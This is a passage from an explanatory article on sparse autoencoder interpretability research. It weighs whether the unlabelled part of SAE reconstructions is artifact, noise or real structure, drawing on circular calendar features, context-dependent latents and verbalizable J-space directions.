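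In at least one SAE, the active latents can predict part of the error, so that part isn't noise unrelated to them. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a small network to predict an SAE's error at the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B from the latents active on the same token. Adding its prediction to the reconstruction lowered the error by 23 percent. The original reconstruction changed the model's predictions 3.0 times as much as a random change of the same size, and the corrected one changed them 2.1 times as much.

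This is evidence against noise, but mostly in favour of an artifact. About 95 percent of the correction was a linear function of the active latents, which only changes the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. A better decoder would therefore give the same gain. The other 5 percent depends on pairs of latents, and only this part supports the study's hypothesis that activations encode how concepts combine, so that "surprise" means something different beside "birthday" than beside "diagnosis". One experiment on a single layer is limited evidence for that hypothesis, and the random baseline has the weakness that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

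A reconstruction can also do damage because of its form rather than because information is missing. Engels (2025) reports in the thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* that fine-tuning the rest of the model around a fixed SAE closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap in prediction loss. Later layers may have adapted to the distorted vectors, though earlier layers may also have adapted to encode information in a form the dictionary keeps.

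### Variables that don't fit on a list

The argument that the unlabelled part is real structure depends on two claims. The first is that networks use variables that are dense, curved, multi-dimensional or dependent on context, and the second is that these variables make up a good part of what is unlabelled. There is good evidence for the first claim. The retraining experiment supports it for dense variables, because a new dictionary trained after removing the dense subspace had almost no dense latents.

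For curved variables, the clearest case is the calendar. Engels reports that language models represent days of the week and months of the year on circles, and that these circles have a causal effect on what the models do. Suppose a network places day $d$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

with Monday as day 0. Moving forward by one day is a turn of about 51 degrees, so the network could work out "three days after Friday" by turning Friday's point by 154 degrees, which lands on Monday. The position takes two numbers, and neither means anything without the other.

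A dictionary can still describe this circle with seven latents, one for each day, and every label would be accurate. The labelled share would be 100 percent, but the labels would leave out the circle and the arithmetic it makes possible.

A continuous variable such as the time of day is harder to cover. If eight evenly spaced latents divide the day and only one fires at a time, each covers three hours and the average error is 5 percent of the variance. With 16 latents the error falls to 1.3 percent, but adding more never brings it to zero. The boundaries between latents are arbitrary, so dictionaries trained from different seeds could place them differently and be equally good.

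In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the well-supported claim that networks represent many variables as directions from the much stronger claim that they represent everything this way. He uses "monosemanticity" for the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If networks represent everything as directions and every direction has such a meaning, a large enough catalogue of latents would describe the whole model, but either assumption could be false even if the other is true.

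Smith's main example is the counter in a program that repeats a step. The counter has an obvious role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A latent for such a counter in a network would fire on passages with nothing in common, so any label based on those passages would fail. But anyone who understood the program could name the latent immediately. Smith also found latents in small Pythia models that seem to track whether a noun is singular or plural within one circuit, although the passages that activate them most strongly suggest something narrower. He concludes that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which needn't be the same everywhere.

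A network may have some knowledge that no variable represents. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched many moves ahead, and no part of the system has to contain the reason. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He doesn't expect to find a literal search like AlphaZero's inside a language model, but a collection of rules of thumb could also hold knowledge in this tacit way. Such knowledge wouldn't appear in the remainder as an unlabelled latent or as reconstruction error, so a dictionary with a labelled share of 100 percent could still miss it.

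It is much less clear how much of the remainder consists of such variables. The calendar features show that some variables are circular, but not what share of a typical activation they account for. The hypothesis can also become too easy to defend, because one could explain any failure to label a latent as structure of a kind not yet understood. The one-direction model has a similar problem. In a comment thread on the essay, *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, Smith says that a structure with a clear function that doesn't fit the model would be strong evidence against it, and gives the circular features as an example. He adds that people could rescue the model by defining "feature" more vaguely.

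### Latents that disappear when a phrase gets longer

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether latents keep their meaning when the context changes. If latents were independent properties, a yellow shovel should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". The researchers compared the latents active on the noun in "This is a shovel." with those active on it in "This is a yellow shovel.", and went on to add up to five adjectives. They did this for 200 phrases. If $F_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone and $F_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

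$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

If 40 latents fire on "shovel" and 28 of those still fire in "yellow shovel", the share lost is 30 percent. In the reported results, this share was typically between 20 and 60 percent, and it grew with each added adjective and often with depth. The trend was broadly similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Bolik and colleagues think that overlap between latent directions is unlikely to explain a loss this large. Absorption could contribute if "yellow shovel" had its own narrower latent, but Matryoshka dictionaries, which are supposed to reduce absorption, had similar losses. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation, and most of those were close to zero, not strongly suppressed, on the noun where they disappeared. The lost latents also had slightly lower label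 scores than those that stayed.

This fits the structure hypothesis, since it suggests that a latent's activity depends on context in a way its label doesn't mention. But some of the lost latents may have stopped firing in keeping with their labels. For example, a latent for "noun directly after *a*" should fire on the shovel in the first sentence and not in the second. The measure also gives weakly and strongly firing latents equal weight, so part of the loss could come from weak latents falling below their thresholds. In a TopK dictionary some loss is unavoidable, because each newly active latent pushes out another.

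The study also compared latents with human ratings of typicality, in which a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlap between the latents active on a category and those active on its members hardly correlated with these ratings. Raw activations also matched the ratings poorly, so the dictionary probably didn't cause the mismatch. The model may group things differently from people, which would make some of its variables hard to describe in our words.

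### Three meanings of "no name"

A latent can change the model's behaviour in a systematic way and still have no short name. Some such latents are easy to name, like the one that makes Gemma write words about reputation. But a causal effect only guarantees that some description exists, and that description could be as long as a list of every case. "No name" can therefore mean at least three things.

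First, a feature may be unlabelled because no word for it exists yet. Biologists might recognise a protein shape that has never been named, for example, and could coin a name for it. Some of the addition latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a similar case, since researchers mislabelled them until they plotted how the latents responded to sums.

A latent can also have a description that is too long to be useful. Suppose it fires on 500 tokens with nothing in common, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. Specifying an arbitrary set of this size takes about 4,000 bits. If an English word carries about 10 bits, the description needs some 400 words, so a 30-word label can't specify the set. Researchers could look for such latents by allowing longer labels and checking whether accuracy keeps rising on new text.

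In the strongest sense, a variable is unnameable if no human could understand it, however long the explanation. No experiment can confirm that a variable meets this definition, because a later explanation might succeed. The evidence so far doesn't require such variables to exist. A method that labels latents one at a time from passages fails on circles, loop counters and position within a paragraph, but people can describe all three.

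### What a model can put into words

Researchers can also ask which of its own representations a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions that make a model likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. They average the effect of a small change in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ on the final layer, over all later tokens $t'$ and 1,000 prompts:

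$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance of an activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study.

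To test whether this small part matters, they recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 word directions, and the rest. The J-space part carried a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped the item's vector for another item's. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping only the rest at the same strength did so in 5 percent of trials, and in none once they stopped it from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

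Part of this gap arises because the method selects directions by their effect on words. The directions also cover only single-token words, and in roughly the first third of the layers they are mostly uninterpretable.

The 93 percent outside the J-space belongs to the vectors of ordinary concepts like sports, which people can name easily. In another experiment, the model continued a passage correctly in the past tense, but the direction for "past" appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model was using tense, which people can also name, before it was ready to mention it. The rest isn't noise either, since the model can still write fluently with its J-space suppressed, though it struggles with more complex reasoning.

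### The observations set against the hypotheses

In this table, "for" and "against" apply only to the part of the remainder that each observation concerns.

| Observation | Artifact | Noise | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latents go silent where narrower ones fire | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| Latents from a larger dictionary lower a smaller one's error | For | Against | Neutral |
| Many latents appear under only one seed | For | For | For |
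| Dense latents mostly vanish only when their subspace is removed first | Against | Neutral | For |
| The nonlinear error stays constant as some dictionaries grow | Neutral | For | Neutral |
| Restoring either part of the error improves predictions | For | Against | For |
| Active latents predict part of the error, almost all of it linearly | For | Against | Neutral |
| Days and months lie on circles that affect the output | Against | Neutral | For |
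| Adding adjectives switches off 20 to 60 percent of a noun's latents | Neutral | Neutral | Weakly for |
| Most of a concept's variance hardly affects whether the model reports it | Neutral | Weakly for | Neutral |
| The model writes fluently with its J-space suppressed | Neutral | Against | Neutral |
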